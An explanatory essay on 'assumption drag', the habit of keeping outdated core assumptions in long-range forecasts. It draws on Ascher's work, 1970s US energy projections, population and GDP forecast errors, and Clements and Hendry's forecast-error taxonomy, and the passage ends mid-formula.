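# Assumption drag: why core assumptions matter more than method in forecast accuracy

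## What assumption drag means

Assumption drag is the continued use of an assumption in a forecast after the data have contradicted it. The term comes from the political scientist William Ascher, who in *Forecasting* (1978) examined fifty years of expert forecasts of American population, economic growth, energy, transportation and technology. Ascher concluded that accuracy depended mostly on a few assumptions about the wider world, that forecasters often kept those assumptions too long, and that sophisticated methods did little to help.

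Forecast accuracy mattered to the policy-makers and planners Ascher wrote for, because governments of the 1970s spent billions of dollars based on forecasts and committed themselves to policies that would run for decades. Energy planners, for example, have to estimate demand years ahead because power stations, mines and tanker ports take years to build. In January 1970 the US Department of the Interior asked an industry advisory board to project the country's energy outlook as far towards the end of the century as it could. The board set up a committee of more than 200 people, most of them from the oil, gas, coal and nuclear industries. The committee's first instalment, the National Petroleum Council's *U.S. Energy Outlook* (1971), estimated that about $375 billion of investment would be needed by 1985.

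Politicians also used forecasts to sell policies. In late 1973 President Nixon announced a plan to end oil imports by 1980 and illustrated it with a graph. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) describes the graph as a sketch with almost no analysis behind it. Imports were higher in 1980 than in 1973.

### How forecasters build a long-range forecast

The council's 1971 forecast is a good example because its authors wrote down most of what went into it. Like almost any long-range forecast, it has four parts: data, core assumptions, a method and an output.

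The data were mainly government figures for past energy use. Americans used 44.6 quadrillion British thermal units in 1960 and 67.8 quadrillion in 1970. (A British thermal unit is the heat that warms a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit. Energy analysts call a quadrillion of them a quad.)

A core assumption is a belief about the wider setting of a forecast, which the forecaster chooses largely before applying any method. The council's core assumptions appear in Lane (1977), *Consensus Forecast of U.S. Energy Supply and Demand to the Year 2000*, a review of twenty-one energy studies for Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The council assumed that gross national product (GNP), the value of everything the country's residents produce, would grow by 4.2 percent a year after inflation, that the real cost of energy would not change, and that population would grow by 1.1 percent a year.

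The council also implicitly assumed that a dollar of output would take as much energy in 1985 as it had in 1970. Energy use equals economic output multiplied by the energy used per dollar of output, so its growth rate is roughly the sum of the growth rates of those two things. The council expected energy use and output both to grow by 4.2 percent a year, which leaves no growth in energy used per dollar. It did not start from this ratio, and even warned that the ratio had changed in the past and was a shaky basis for a projection.

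Forecasters often borrow their core assumptions and may not know how old the borrowed numbers are. According to Lane, energy analysts of the period mostly took population growth figures from bodies such as the Census Bureau and usually left the GNP projection to a separate group.

A method is the procedure that turns data and assumptions into a forecast. Energy forecasters had many to choose from, including an expert's intuition, a straight line on logarithmic graph paper, a regression of energy use on GNP, a poll of experts, and questionnaires to fuel companies. At the National Petroleum Council, one task group estimated yearly growth for electric utilities (6.7 percent), non-energy uses such as petrochemicals (5.4), transportation (3.7), homes and businesses (2.5) and industry (2.2), then added up the results. Other groups separately estimated demand and supply for each fuel. These groups'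 total for 1985 was 2.1 percent lower, and the coordinators closed the gap with extra imported oil and domestic coal, in a proportion they admitted was arbitrary.

The output was 83.5 quads in 1975, 102.6 in 1980 and 124.9 in 1985. By December 1972 the council also had a longer projection, which reached 200 quads in 2000.

In March 1974, after the Arab oil embargo of the previous autumn had raised prices, the council changed some of the assumptions but kept the old projection as its starting point. Lane reports that the new version assumed population would grow by 1.0 percent a year and the real price of energy would double between 1970 and 1985. The projection for 1985 fell to 114.4 quads, a drop of about 8 percent, which was four times the gap that the coordinators had closed by hand.

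### Horizon, error and conditional projections

A forecast's horizon is the time between when it is made and the date it predicts for. The horizon was fourteen years for the council's 1985 figure and about twenty-eight for the 2000 figure. Craig and colleagues reserve "long-term" for horizons of two decades or more. Small errors in a growth rate compound over that much time. There is also more time, they argue, for some event to change the relationships that a model assumes.

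They put actual US energy use in 2000 at 103 exajoules, or about 98 quads. The council's forecast of 200 quads was therefore too high by 105 percent of actual use. Analysts disagree about whether to divide the error by the actual figure or by the forecast, and either is correct. Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl (2005), in *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?*, divide by the forecast, which would make the council's error 51 percent. The error is larger still when measured on growth, because the council expected use to rise by 132 quads after 1970 and it rose by about 30.

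A forecast can also look more accurate than it is when it is checked at only one date. In 1963, researchers at the institute Resources for the Future projected energy use in 1980 about correctly. According to Craig and colleagues, they had set growth too low for the 1960s and too high for the 1970s, and the two errors cancelled out. Their middle projection for 2000 was 37 percent too high.

Analysts often summarize the accuracy of many forecasts with the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared misses. Squaring makes large misses count for more. Two forecasts that each miss by 10 quads have a mean squared error of 100. If one is perfect and the other misses by 20, the average miss is the same but the mean squared error is 200. The root mean squared error is the square root of this figure and is in the original units. The choice between the two measures changes how large a finding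 sounds. Engelke, Heinisch and Schult (2019), in *How Forecast Accuracy Depends on Conditioning Assumptions*, studied forecasts of German gross domestic product (GDP) and found a root mean squared error of 1.52 percent. They estimated that it would have been 1.13 percent with no errors in the underlying assumptions. That is a reduction of about a quarter in the root mean squared error, but about 45 percent in the mean squared error.

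All of this supposes that the number was a forecast. The National Petroleum Council insisted that it had produced a conditional projection, which is a statement of what would follow if given assumptions held, without a claim that they will. In the covering letter to the Secretary of the Interior, it described the contents as "strictly a set of projections", to serve as benchmarks for judging changes in policy. In the summary, it conceded that the assumptions were generally optimistic, and that the assumed level of oil and gas exploration was unlikely without better economic conditions and policies. Yet a few pages later it made a forecast, writing that energy consumption "will probably grow" by 4.2 percent a year.

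Whether a number is labelled a projection or a forecast affects how to interpret a miss. Ascher (2005), in *Forecasting for Environmental Decision Making*, gives the example of a climate projection that assumes governments will not enact the Kyoto Protocol. If they do, the gap between projection and outcome is not an error in the way it would be for an absolute forecast. The council could likewise argue that its conditions ended with the embargo. This defence is limited, because people plan with such numbers whatever they are called, and somebody chose the conditions. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), which publishes the US government's yearly energy outlook, assumes in its reference case that current laws stay unchanged. It still compares its old reference cases with outcomes and reports the average absolute percentage difference, which is the average size of the misses regardless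 of direction.

### Two claims that are easy to confuse

Ascher concluded that assumptions affect forecast accuracy more than method does, and that assumptions tend to be out of date. Either claim could be true without the other, and "assumption drag" refers to the second.

The council's assumption of flat energy prices turned out badly wrong, but it was hardly out of date in July 1971. The real price of crude oil was still below its level of a decade earlier, and the embargo was more than two years away. Someone with the newest price data could have assumed the same thing, although the council itself saw signs that energy costs would rise. Up-to-date assumptions did not guarantee a good result later, either. Lane, who finished the Oak Ridge review in early 1976, set aside the forecasts that extended historical growth and relied on those that allowed for high prices and conservation. Actual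 use in 2000 was still below Lane's range of 120 to 150 quads.

An assumption can also be out of date without affecting the forecast much. Suppose the council had kept its old population growth rate of 1.1 percent in 1974 instead of cutting it to 1.0 percent. After fifteen years, its projected population would be about 1.5 percent higher, and so would its projected energy use if use per person stayed the same. A change of method could easily alter the forecast by more.

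The two claims call for different remedies. Checking the latest data is an easy fix if the problem is outdated assumptions, but it won't help if up-to-date assumptions fail too. Forecasters then have to rely on wider ranges and on plans that still work if the forecast is wrong.

Establishing assumption drag requires knowing what the data showed when the forecast was made, since a large error alone is not enough. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe a case where the timing fits this pattern. Danish road traffic declined after the oil crises of 1973 and 1979, for the first time in decades. Forecasters took the decline for a lasting trend and recalibrated their models to it. They kept using these updated assumptions from the 1970s when traffic boomed again in the 1980s, and the inaccuracy of their forecasts rose from 3 to 55 percent in about a decade.

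American energy forecasts after the embargo are harder to judge. Dupree and West (1972), in *United States energy through the year 2000*, the Interior Department's forecast, expected the country to use about 201 exajoules in 2000. Dupree's 1975 revision accounted for higher prices and new policies and lowered the forecast to 172, still two-thirds above the actual 103. Assumption drag may explain part of the excess, but part may also be because nobody in 1975 could know how far Americans would learn to economise. Slow revision is not always a fault, either. *Forecasting with Uncertain Persistence*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, shows that when forecasters are unsure how long a change will last, even correctly specified forecasts may react too little at short horizons and too much at long ones.

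The claim that assumptions outweigh method has a different problem, in that it is hard to separate the two. A regression of energy use on GNP builds in a fixed relationship between them. That relationship, which the embargo broke, is both part of the method and a belief about the future. Craig and colleagues observe that every forecasting approach reflects a worldview, often through hidden assumptions. Whether people blame assumptions or method for much of the American miss therefore depends on how they classify the fixed relationship.

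Similar forecasts from different methods do not prove that method hardly matters. The council's contributors disagreed substantially about individual sectors, yet nearly all of them had total energy use growing by 4.1 or 4.2 percent a year. Other studies in Lane's review reached similar results in different ways. One that broke demand into 27 end uses reached 177 quads for 2000, and one that capped what a household could possibly use gave an upper limit of 187. But most of these methods extrapolated past trends, so they were not very different to begin with, and Ascher warns that environmental forecasters commonly share outlooks, methods and data.

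The German figures have a similar gap. They suggest that wrong assumptions account for a good deal of the error, but they don't separate method from the other causes of the remainder. In a follow-up, *Assumption Errors and Forecast Accuracy*, Heinisch, Scaramella and Schult (2025) found that ordinary regression understates the influence of assumption errors, particularly those about world trade. The effect of wrong oil price assumptions remained ambiguous.

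Four kinds of evidence can test the two claims. Track records show how past forecasts compared with what happened, and where the forecasters wrote down their assumptions, a reader can also check how old those were. Theory can show how much error a wrong assumption adds as the forecast horizon lengthens, and why a sensible forecaster might be slow to drop it. In a rerun, an analyst feeds an old model the actual values of its inputs and sees how much of the error disappears, which tests how much the assumptions mattered while the method stays fixed. In a contest between methods, every entrant forecasts the same thing from the same data, and the spread in their scores gives an idea of how much the choice of method mattered.

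## Ascher's comparison of fifty years of forecasts

Ascher based his conclusions in *Forecasting* on track records from five fields that affect each other. Population influences economic output, and both influence how much energy and transport a country uses, so an economist's forecast can become a core assumption in an energy planner's.

An error in the first forecast in this chain can carry through to the last. If demographers expect the population to grow by 1.5 percent a year and it grows by 1.0 percent, economists who are right about output per person will still expect GNP to grow about half a percentage point a year too fast. Energy forecasters who are right about energy use per dollar of GNP will repeat the error. After twenty years, even a sound energy model will give a forecast about 10 percent too high.

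### Measuring the error

Ascher judged forecasts of total population by their growth rate, according to a Census Bureau working paper, *Accuracy of the U.S. Census Bureau National Population Projections*. The percentage error in the population itself depends on the horizon. In the example above, the same half-percentage-point error in the growth rate makes the population forecast 2.5 percent too high after five years and about 10 percent too high after twenty. Using the growth rate therefore lets analysts compare forecasts with different horizons and for countries of different sizes.

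In *The Accuracy of Population Projections*, Stoto (1979) applied a measure with the same advantages to a sample of projections by the Census Bureau and the United Nations. The spread of the errors was fairly stable, so Stoto used it to put ranges around new projections. For instance, if growth rates had typically been wrong by half a percentage point, a demographer could put a range of roughly 10 percent either way around a twenty-year projection without knowing which assumption would fail next.

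Growth rates leave out errors in the starting level. If a forecaster starts with a count that is 2 percent too low and predicts the growth rate exactly, the forecast will stay 2 percent too low throughout. Poor starting data badly damaged some of the Census Bureau's forecasts, and Armstrong, Brodie and McIntyre (1987), in *Forecasting Methods for Marketing*, identified the estimate of the current level as a major source of error, especially at short horizons.

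The analyst also has to decide which number counts as the forecast. The Census Bureau usually publishes several series based on different assumptions, and its working paper evaluates only the middle one, which the Bureau prefers and most people use. Finally, the analyst needs a benchmark for the errors. The working paper uses a "naive" forecast in which current rates continue. If a demographer's forecast is no more accurate than that, choosing the assumptions more carefully has not improved it.

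### Population and the economy

American population forecasts of the 1930s show how much can depend on one core assumption. Birth rates were low, and experts assumed they would stay about the same. That implied slow growth and a rapidly ageing population. The baby boom followed, and the projections of the 1930s and 1940s were quite poor, according to the Council on Contemporary Families' *Don't Panic*.

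Fertility was low in the 1930s, so assuming low fertility then agreed with the latest data and was not assumption drag. The term fits only forecasters who kept the assumption after births had risen, and it is hard to say when they should have dropped it. In 1946 the Social Security Administration prepared four projections with different levels of births, deaths and migration. By then births had been above their 1930s level for several years, but a demographer could reasonably have attributed that to the war.

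The assumption that current rates would continue failed badly in the 1930s, but it often did better than the assumptions the Census Bureau chose for its later forecasts. The Bureau's demographers missed turning points, particularly in fertility and immigration. Demographers can evidently err by predicting changes that don't happen, as well as by missing real ones.

Economic forecasts depend on assumptions about things such as world trade and oil prices. Engelke and colleagues studied German GDP forecasts and found that more than 75 percent of the squared errors moved together with squared errors in the assumptions. They estimated that correct assumptions would have removed about 45 percent of the mean squared error. Errors can move together without one causing all of the other. A recession abroad, for example, can upset both the assumption about world trade and the forecast of German output.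 Neither figure measures drag, because the researchers compared the assumptions with what later happened and not with the data available at the time.

### Energy and transport

In 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast electricity demand from its historical growth rate. It then assumed, based on judgment, that nuclear power would supply a growing share. Craig and colleagues say the commission designed the report to sell nuclear power plants. This optimism led utilities to subsidise early orders, often with government help. After the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, growth in electricity use dropped to a few percent a year. The cost of nuclear plants did not fall as predicted, and by the 1980s new orders had stopped.

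The assumption that electricity use would grow steadily fit the data in 1962 and became outdated only when growth slowed. But the commission's forecast suggests that an assumption might also survive because somebody benefits from it. An agency that wants more power stations has little reason to look for signs that demand is slowing. Outsiders can't easily distinguish this from an honest delay in updating the assumption.

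Ascher's book came out in April 1978, less than five years after the embargo, so he could not yet compare energy forecasts for 1980, 1985 or 2000 with actual use. Some of the largest errors in American energy forecasts, including those in the National Petroleum Council's projection for 2000, became measurable only later.

Transport forecasters rely on forecasts of population, income and fuel prices, since traffic depends on all three. An outdated assumption about any of them can make the traffic forecast inaccurate. Updating an assumption can also introduce errors, as it did when the Danish road forecasters mistook a temporary decline for a structural shift.

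### Technology

Many technology forecasts predict an event, such as the arrival of a working machine, instead of a quantity, which makes them harder to score. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) lists a 1979 article by Ascher as one of the few studies of how accurate technology forecasts have been.

The results depend a good deal on the scoring rule. Kott and Perconti describe a 2013 study by Fye and coworkers, who counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30 percent of the horizon on either side of the predicted year. A ten-year forecast could be up to three years early or late, and a twenty-year forecast up to six. Although this rule gave long-range forecasts more room for error, only 14 percent succeeded at horizons of eleven years or more, compared with about 38 or 39 percent at horizons of up to ten years.

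Kott and Perconti reached a much more favourable result, finding overall accuracy "quite high". They took 81 statements about military technology in 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists made 637 assessments of them. A statement counted as entirely true if anyone in a technologically developed country had built and tested the system, put it on sale or started using it, even experimentally.

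This rule is more generous than the one Fye and coworkers used. Kott and Perconti would count a technology that arrived fifteen years early as a success, but Fye's group would not. Kott and Perconti also left out vague statements and removed qualifiers, so a forecaster who had written that something might be possible by 2020 got the same credit as one who had predicted it outright. Their result is good evidence that people could name many of the military technologies that would exist in 2020, but weaker evidence that they could predict when those technologies would arrive.

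Accuracy differed between areas of technology too. A 2002 study by Albright, which Kott and Perconti also describe, examined forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, compared with less than half in every other field. This may be because the forecasters expected rapid progress everywhere, but only computing sustained it for 33 years. If so, the same assumption produced good forecasts in one field and poor ones in others, as one would expect from Ascher's view of core assumptions.

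### Why experts keep old assumptions

According to an account that later researchers trace to Ascher, assumption drag occurs because forecasters struggle to tell a structural shift from a temporary fluctuation. Birth rates, traffic and energy use all vary from year to year, so a new figure that departs from the old trend may or may not mean that the trend has changed. Forecasters who mistake a real shift for a fluctuation keep the old assumption and make large errors. The errors shrink once they build the new trend into their next forecasts.

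Forecasters are more prone to assumption drag when they cannot explain the trend. Demographers have no well-established theory of why people have the number of children they do, so they rely heavily on extending current trends. When births are higher than expected, they often have to wait for more data to tell whether the increase will last, whereas an engineer who knows why a machine is using more fuel can tell from the cause. Waiting is sensible if most departures from the trend turn out to be temporary.

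If assumption drag is the cause, errors should jump just after a shift, fall on the same side of the outcome in successive forecasts, and then shrink. If errors are just as large in stable periods, or fall on both sides of the outcome, they probably have another cause.

Specialisation makes the delay longer. Lane found that energy analysts of the 1970s mostly borrowed their population and GNP assumptions, and a specialist is badly placed to notice that a figure from another field is out of date. Suppose demographers take three years to accept that fertility has fallen and another year to publish a new projection. An energy group that updates its borrowed inputs every two years could still be using the old fertility rate six years after the fall, without anyone having been especially careless.

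Large studies are also slow to update. The National Petroleum Council took about eighteen months to produce the first instalment of its outlook, and a committee that large cannot easily start again each time an input changes. An analyst who makes a rough estimate in a week can at least use current data.

### Method, horizon and progress over time

Armstrong and colleagues concluded from Ascher's historical review that large errors were common and that forecasters had made little progress over the previous few decades, even though economists had gained computers and statistical models. This supports Ascher's doubts about method, since forecasts should have improved if better methods were the main route to accuracy. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the world may have become harder to predict over the same period. For example, the oil embargo came in the 1970s, when many of the newer models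 got their first real test.

The Census Bureau's forecasts from the 1990s were much more accurate than its earlier ones, but its working paper attributes most of the improvement to steadier trends in births, deaths and migration. An analyst who looked only at the errors might have concluded that the Bureau had become better at forecasting.

The effects of horizon and of outdated assumptions are also easy to confuse. A forecast for 1980 made in 1975 has both a shorter horizon and newer data than one made in 1960, and either could make it more accurate. An analyst can partly separate the two effects by comparing forecasts with the same horizon but inputs of different ages.

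Parts of a forecast can be older than its official date. Suppose an energy forecast made in 1975 for 1980 uses a population projection from 1967. The horizon is five years for most of the forecast but thirteen for population. The Census Bureau paper cites a study by Smith and Sincich in which the error in population forecasts grew roughly in proportion to the length of the horizon. On that pattern, the old projection would have about 2.6 times as much error as a new one. Replacing it would take an afternoon and might improve the forecast more than a year's work on the energy model.

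### Complex models

In 1981 Ascher returned to the question of whether complex models were worth having. He judged that their accuracy in forecasting economic and energy trends was undistinguished and would remain so. Past errors can show that a group of models did no better than simpler methods, but arguing that future models will do no better either requires a theoretical reason. Ascher relied on both empirical and theoretical grounds, and the theoretical reason most consistent with his earlier work is that somebody still has to choose a complex model's core assumptions.

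Ascher nevertheless saw two uses for complex models. They can represent how parts of a system affect each other. If a government requires more efficient cars, for example, people buy less petrol, the price may fall, and the lower price may encourage more driving. Separate forecasts of car sales and oil prices would miss this. Complex models also keep results that seem wrong at first until somebody explains them, whereas a person forecasting by judgment may drop such results without noticing.

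Ascher thought forecasters could make better use of both advantages. They could build models with more varied structures, so that they would not all share one mistake, and add models of small-scale processes, such as the decisions of households or firms, to the usual models of whole economies. He also proposed modelling how governments respond to the trends being forecast, and combining models that analysts run mechanically with models whose results they adjust by judgment.

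The last of these suggestions matters for interpreting track records. When an analyst adjusts a model's output because it looks too high, the accuracy of the published forecast depends partly on the analyst's outlook. If a study classifies that forecast under "econometric model", the method may get credit for a good adjustment or blame for a bad one.

### Ascher's view in 2005

In 2005, Ascher was still wary of complexity when he wrote about environmental forecasting for the US National Research Council. He recommended that forecasters first consider a wide range of possible influences, then keep only those they understand well enough to model. He warned that highly complex models with poorly understood factors can add error and make it harder to tell how uncertain the result is.

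Leaving a factor out of a model is also risky, because the omission works as a core assumption even though it may not appear in the list of inputs. Ascher's example was the models associated with the Club of Rome, a group best known for *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which simulated world population, resources and pollution. Critics complained that these models left out technological progress. The early versions also assumed that nobody would respond as pollution rose and resources ran down. Some economists instead assume that society will respond in the cheapest way. Ascher doubted this too, because policies change slowly and politicians have their own interests.

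The most useful part of the paper for judging forecasts is its discussion of how to test a model whose predictions will not come due for decades. Ascher considered four tests and found problems with each:

- An analyst can check the model's short-term forecasts. These may be good simply because nothing has changed yet.
- An analyst can look at the track record of the method. But a method may work well in one period and badly in another, and its developers may have changed it since.
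- In backcasting, the analyst sees whether the model can reproduce the past. Modellers usually choose its parameters to fit past patterns, so success is not surprising, and the parameters may change in future.
- An analyst can compare several models. If they disagree, the results are clearly uncertain, but agreement does not make them reliable.

Ascher thought the tests could still expose weak models, and that researchers should find out whether combining the tests works better. A model that fails to reproduce the past has a problem, but one that reproduces it may still be wrong in other ways.

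The second problem applies to his own book. If methods perform differently in different periods, a comparison that ends in the 1970s cannot establish how a method will perform later. This objection is weaker against Ascher's conclusion about assumptions, since every method needs some, but their importance relative to method could also change with the period. When trends are steady, most sensible assumptions give similar results, so differences in method are easier to see.

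Ascher did see progress in how forecasters presented uncertainty. Over the previous thirty years, they had largely stopped publishing only the most likely trend and had developed good ways of showing how results change with the inputs. But the manuals that traffic engineers used to calculate how many vehicles a road could carry still gave single figures, usually averages, with no indication of uncertainty. Forecasters were also tempted to understate uncertainty because they feared losing credibility.

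One remedy Ascher discussed was to show the results of several models or experts side by side, without forcing them into a consensus. This is meant to show which assumptions people dispute and how much difference they make. If two groups forecast very different energy use because one expects faster economic growth, readers can see that they need to think about growth before they argue about energy models. Ascher wrote that researchers still had to evaluate whether this helps decision makers prepare for being wrong.

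### Problems with the comparison

A historical comparison can contain less evidence than its number of forecasts suggests. The seventeen forecasts in the Census Bureau paper, with starting years from 1947 to 1994, overlapped, so several missed the same changes in births and immigration. Seventeen forecasts that run through one baby boom provide little more evidence about turning points than a single forecast does. Errors within a forecast are also related, because a forecaster who overestimates growth in the first year will often overestimate it in the fifth. Small samples make it difficult to calculate how much of a difference between two methods could be due to chance.

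Shared shocks also affect the comparison between assumptions and method. When an oil embargo makes every forecast too high, the forecasts resemble each other and method seems unimportant. That conclusion is fair for a period with an embargo, but in a calmer period the same methods might produce smaller errors, and the differences between methods might be larger relative to those errors.

Forecasters also choose their methods according to their training, their budget and the question, so the methods are not randomly assigned. A government may pay for an elaborate model because the problem is difficult, while an analyst draws a trend line for something that has grown steadily for years. The trend line may then have a better record even if the elaborate model would have beaten it on the same problem. The bias can instead favor elaborate models if the best-funded groups have the best data. Contests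 between methods avoid both problems.

A better sample is less help in separating assumptions from method, because the analyst has to decide where to draw the line. In 2005 Ascher listed eleven aspects of a forecasting effort. He put the general approach, such as an econometric model or an extrapolation, under one heading and the theory inside it, such as the link between industrial growth and pollution, under another. By that scheme, the fixed ratio of energy use to GNP, which is hard to class as either assumption or method, would count as theory.

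Ascher described a similar difficulty in earthquake forecasting. Geologists distinguish uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. If a model treats earthquakes as random events spread across a region, most of the uncertainty seems to come from chance. If it includes individual, poorly understood faults, much more seems to come from lack of knowledge, though the total uncertainty is about the same. Similarly, the share of a forecast's error attributed to assumptions rather than method may depend on how much the forecaster built into the model and how much they left as an input.

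Accuracy is also an incomplete test when people act on forecasts. Craig and colleagues point out that a forecast can turn out wrong because people heeded its warning. If a forecast of rising energy use persuades a government to encourage conservation, and use then rises less, the forecast will look too high. A large error is therefore not always a sign of a poor assumption, but analysts need some evidence that the warning changed what people did before they excuse a forecast for this reason.

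Shubik (1979) reviewed the book in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, and Armstrong and colleagues cited it eight years later in their survey of research. Some of the findings they collected are hard to reconcile with Ascher's conclusions, because they favor one family of methods at the long horizons he cared about. One researcher had located twenty studies of long-range forecasting, of which fifteen found econometric models more accurate than other methods and two found them less accurate.

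Armstrong and colleagues also found that correct inputs helped less than one would expect. Eighteen studies had compared econometric forecasts that used the actual values of the inputs with forecasts that used predicted values. Using the actual values improved accuracy in three studies, made no difference in five and reduced it in ten. Armstrong and colleagues called these findings strange, and suspected that the comparison was often unfair because analysts had adjusted the forecasts with predicted inputs by judgment but not the ones with actual inputs. They added that their conclusions came mostly from short-term market forecasts and probably did not hold where large changes were involved, as in long-range forecasting.

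## Why a wrong assumption can outweigh the choice of method

Correct inputs made forecasts worse in many of the studies that Armstrong and colleagues collected. Unfair comparisons are one possible reason. Another is that a forecast's error has several parts that can partly cancel, so removing one may make the total larger.

### Input error, model error and noise

Suppose a forecaster wants to predict energy use, y, from economic output, x. The true relationship is y = g(x) + e, where e is noise, meaning everything about y that nobody could have worked out from x. The forecaster knows neither g nor the future value of x, and so puts an assumed value, a, into a method, f. The forecast is f(a), and its error is

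f(a) − y = [f(a) − f(x)] + [f(x) − g(x)] − e

The input error, f(a) − f(x), is how far the forecast would move if the forecaster replaced the assumed value with the true one. The error that would remain consists of the fault in the method, f(x) − g(x), and the noise. Nobody can separate the two in a single forecast, because nobody knows g. Over many forecasts, the noise should average out to about zero, while a faulty method may keep missing in the same direction.

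Errors from a wrong input and a faulty method can offset each other. If the input makes a forecast 20 quads too high and the method makes it 15 quads too low, the forecast is only 5 quads too high. Correcting the input alone would leave it 15 quads too low. Errors in different sectors offset each other in a similar way in the US government's energy forecasts of 1982 to 2003. *An Evaluation of errors in US energy forecasts* found that small errors in total consumption concealed much larger errors for individual sectors.

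Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to why a forecast went wrong. In *The Record and Improvability of Economic Forecasting*, Zarnowitz notes that the public judges economists by overall accuracy, even though this measure does not distinguish a badly specified model from a wrong assumption about outside events. Zarnowitz adds that one could argue economists should answer mainly for the model.

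### Fifteen years of the wrong growth rate

Error from a wrong assumption grows faster than error from random noise. Suppose random events push growth up or down by about 2 percentage points in a typical year. Good and bad years partly cancel, so their total effect grows only with the square root of time. After fifteen years, the level is typically off by about 8 percent. An assumed growth rate that is 2.5 points too high adds error in the same direction every year. The forecast is about 2.5 percent too high after one year, which is hard to tell from noise, but about 44 percent too high after fifteen.

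Suppose two energy forecasters borrow the assumption that output will grow by 3.5 percent a year. One expects energy use to grow as fast as output. The other fits a regression, finds that energy use grows by 0.94 percent for each percent of output growth, and forecasts that energy use will grow by 3.3 percent a year. Output and energy use actually both grow by 1 percent a year.

If energy use starts at 100, it reaches 116 after fifteen years. The simple method forecasts 168 and the regression forecasts 163, which are about 44 and 40 percent too high. Switching to the regression therefore removes only about 4 percentage points of the error, and it does so by luck. Energy use grew as fast as output, but the regression underestimated that growth, which offset some of the error in the growth assumption. Keeping the simple method but halving the mistake in the growth assumption would have made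 the forecast only 20 percent too high.

This result depends on the two methods responding to the assumption in nearly the same way. A third forecaster might have studied appliances and factories one by one and concluded that energy use would grow by 1.5 percent a year, even in a fast-growing economy. That forecast would have been only about 8 percent too high, so the choice of method would have mattered a great deal. The arithmetic shows that a wrong assumption can outweigh method, but measuring how often this happens requires track records and experiments.

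Combining forecasts may not help much if they share a wrong assumption. Suppose ten models use the same wrong input, which makes all of them 20 percent too high, and each also has an independent error of about 10 percent. A single model then has a root mean squared error of about 22 percent. Averaging all ten removes most of their independent errors but leaves the shared one, so the figure falls only to about 20 percent.

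### When the average moves

Economists have studied more formally which mistakes make forecasts fail. Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, list seven sources of forecast error:

- a change in averages or trends after the forecaster has made the forecast
- a change, also after the forecast, in how strongly variables respond to each other or to their own past
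- wrong averages or trends in the model of the past
- wrong responses in the model of the past
- badly measured data, especially the latest figures
- imprecise estimates of the model's parameters
- unpredictable noise

Clements and Hendry then ask which of these sources of error repeatedly push forecasts in one direction. Changed averages do, and wrong past averages and bad starting data can. The others mostly make errors more scattered, though some can also cause bias. They conclude that the main cause of systematic failure is unexpected changes in averages and trends, which they call location shifts (the same thing as structural shifts). Hendry (2000) had reached a similar conclusion in *A General Forecast-error Taxonomy* without relying on any particular type of model.

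An example shows why these shifts do so much damage. Suppose unemployment has long averaged 5 percent, and any gap between the current rate and that average halves each year. A forecaster has modelled this perfectly but does not notice when the long-run average rises to 8 percent.

| Year after the shift | Actual unemployment | Forecast from the model | Forecast of no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
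| 2 | 7.25 | 5.75 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 7.63 | 6.13 | 7.25 |

The model keeps pulling unemployment back towards 5 percent, so its forecast is 1.5 points too low every year, even though the forecaster enters the latest figure each time. Someone who predicts that next year will be like this year also misses by 1.5 points at first, but then by only 0.75 and 0.38 points.

The no-change forecast is a simple form of differencing: the forecaster works with changes instead of levels, so the old average drops out. For a series that normally grows, Clements and Hendry's version predicts that the next change will equal the last one. In intercept correction, the forecaster instead keeps the model and adds its recent error to the next forecast. In the second year of the example, adding 1.5 to 5.75 gives exactly the right answer. *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025) describes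 a more cautious version that uses the average of several recent errors. With a three-year average, the second-year correction would be only 0.5 points, because two of the three errors came from before the shift.

Neither correction helps with the first miss, and both carry noise from the latest figure into the next forecast. Clements and Hendry show that their differencing rule doubles the noise's contribution to the variance of the errors. If noise were the only source of error, the typical miss would rise by about 40 percent. They describe differencing as a kind of insurance that makes forecasts worse when no shift occurs.

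After the financial crisis of 2007–09, the Office for Budget Responsibility, which makes the UK government's official economic forecasts, kept predicting that productivity growth would return to its earlier rate, but it did not. In the Economics Observatory's *Why can economic forecasts go wrong?*, Castle and Hendry plot the successive forecasts, which rise above the flat line of actual productivity. The forecasts' root mean squared error was 3.63 index points. A rule that quickly replaced the old trend with one based on recent data would have cut it to 1.21.

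This is almost a textbook case of assumption drag, though Castle and Hendry acknowledge that the shift, obvious now, was unclear at the time. They also chose a case where the slowdown lasted. If productivity had recovered, the same rule might have done worse than the official forecasts.

Theory only partly supports the view that inputs are what matter. Hendry and Mizon (2011), in *An Open-model Forecast-error Taxonomy*, studied models whose inputs come from a separate forecast, as when an economist borrows an oil price projection. In one simulation, a variable kept half of its previous value each period and added an input that averaged 5, so the variable averaged 10. The share it kept then rose to three-quarters, which doubled its long-run average to 20. Forecasts failed badly even when the model had the true future inputs, and they were about as bad when it left the input out.

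Hendry and Mizon also found that adding a forecast of an input reduces systematic error only if that forecast is closer to the input's new average than to its old one. A forecaster who keeps using the old average has as much systematic error as one who leaves the input out.

### Two ways to misread new data

All of these corrections require the forecaster to decide how seriously to take a surprising figure. Ascher attributes drag to mistaking a real shift for noise, whereas the Danish road forecasters mistook noise for a real shift.

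A simple updating rule shows the trade-off:

new assumption = old assumption + K × (latest figure − old assumption)

K is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly a forecaster revises an assumption. Suppose the forecaster assumes growth of 3 percent and the latest figure is 1 percent. With K at 0.2, the new assumption is 2.6 percent. If growth is 1 percent again the next year, the assumption falls to 2.28 percent. With K at 1, the forecaster would have gone straight to 1 percent, which would be right if the change was lasting but badly wrong if it was a single bad year.

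The best K depends on how often shifts occur. Let N be the variance of the noise, and let S be the average squared size of a shift multiplied by the chance of one in any year. Over a long period, the mean squared error of the assumption is

[K²N + (1 − K)²S] / [K(2 − K)]

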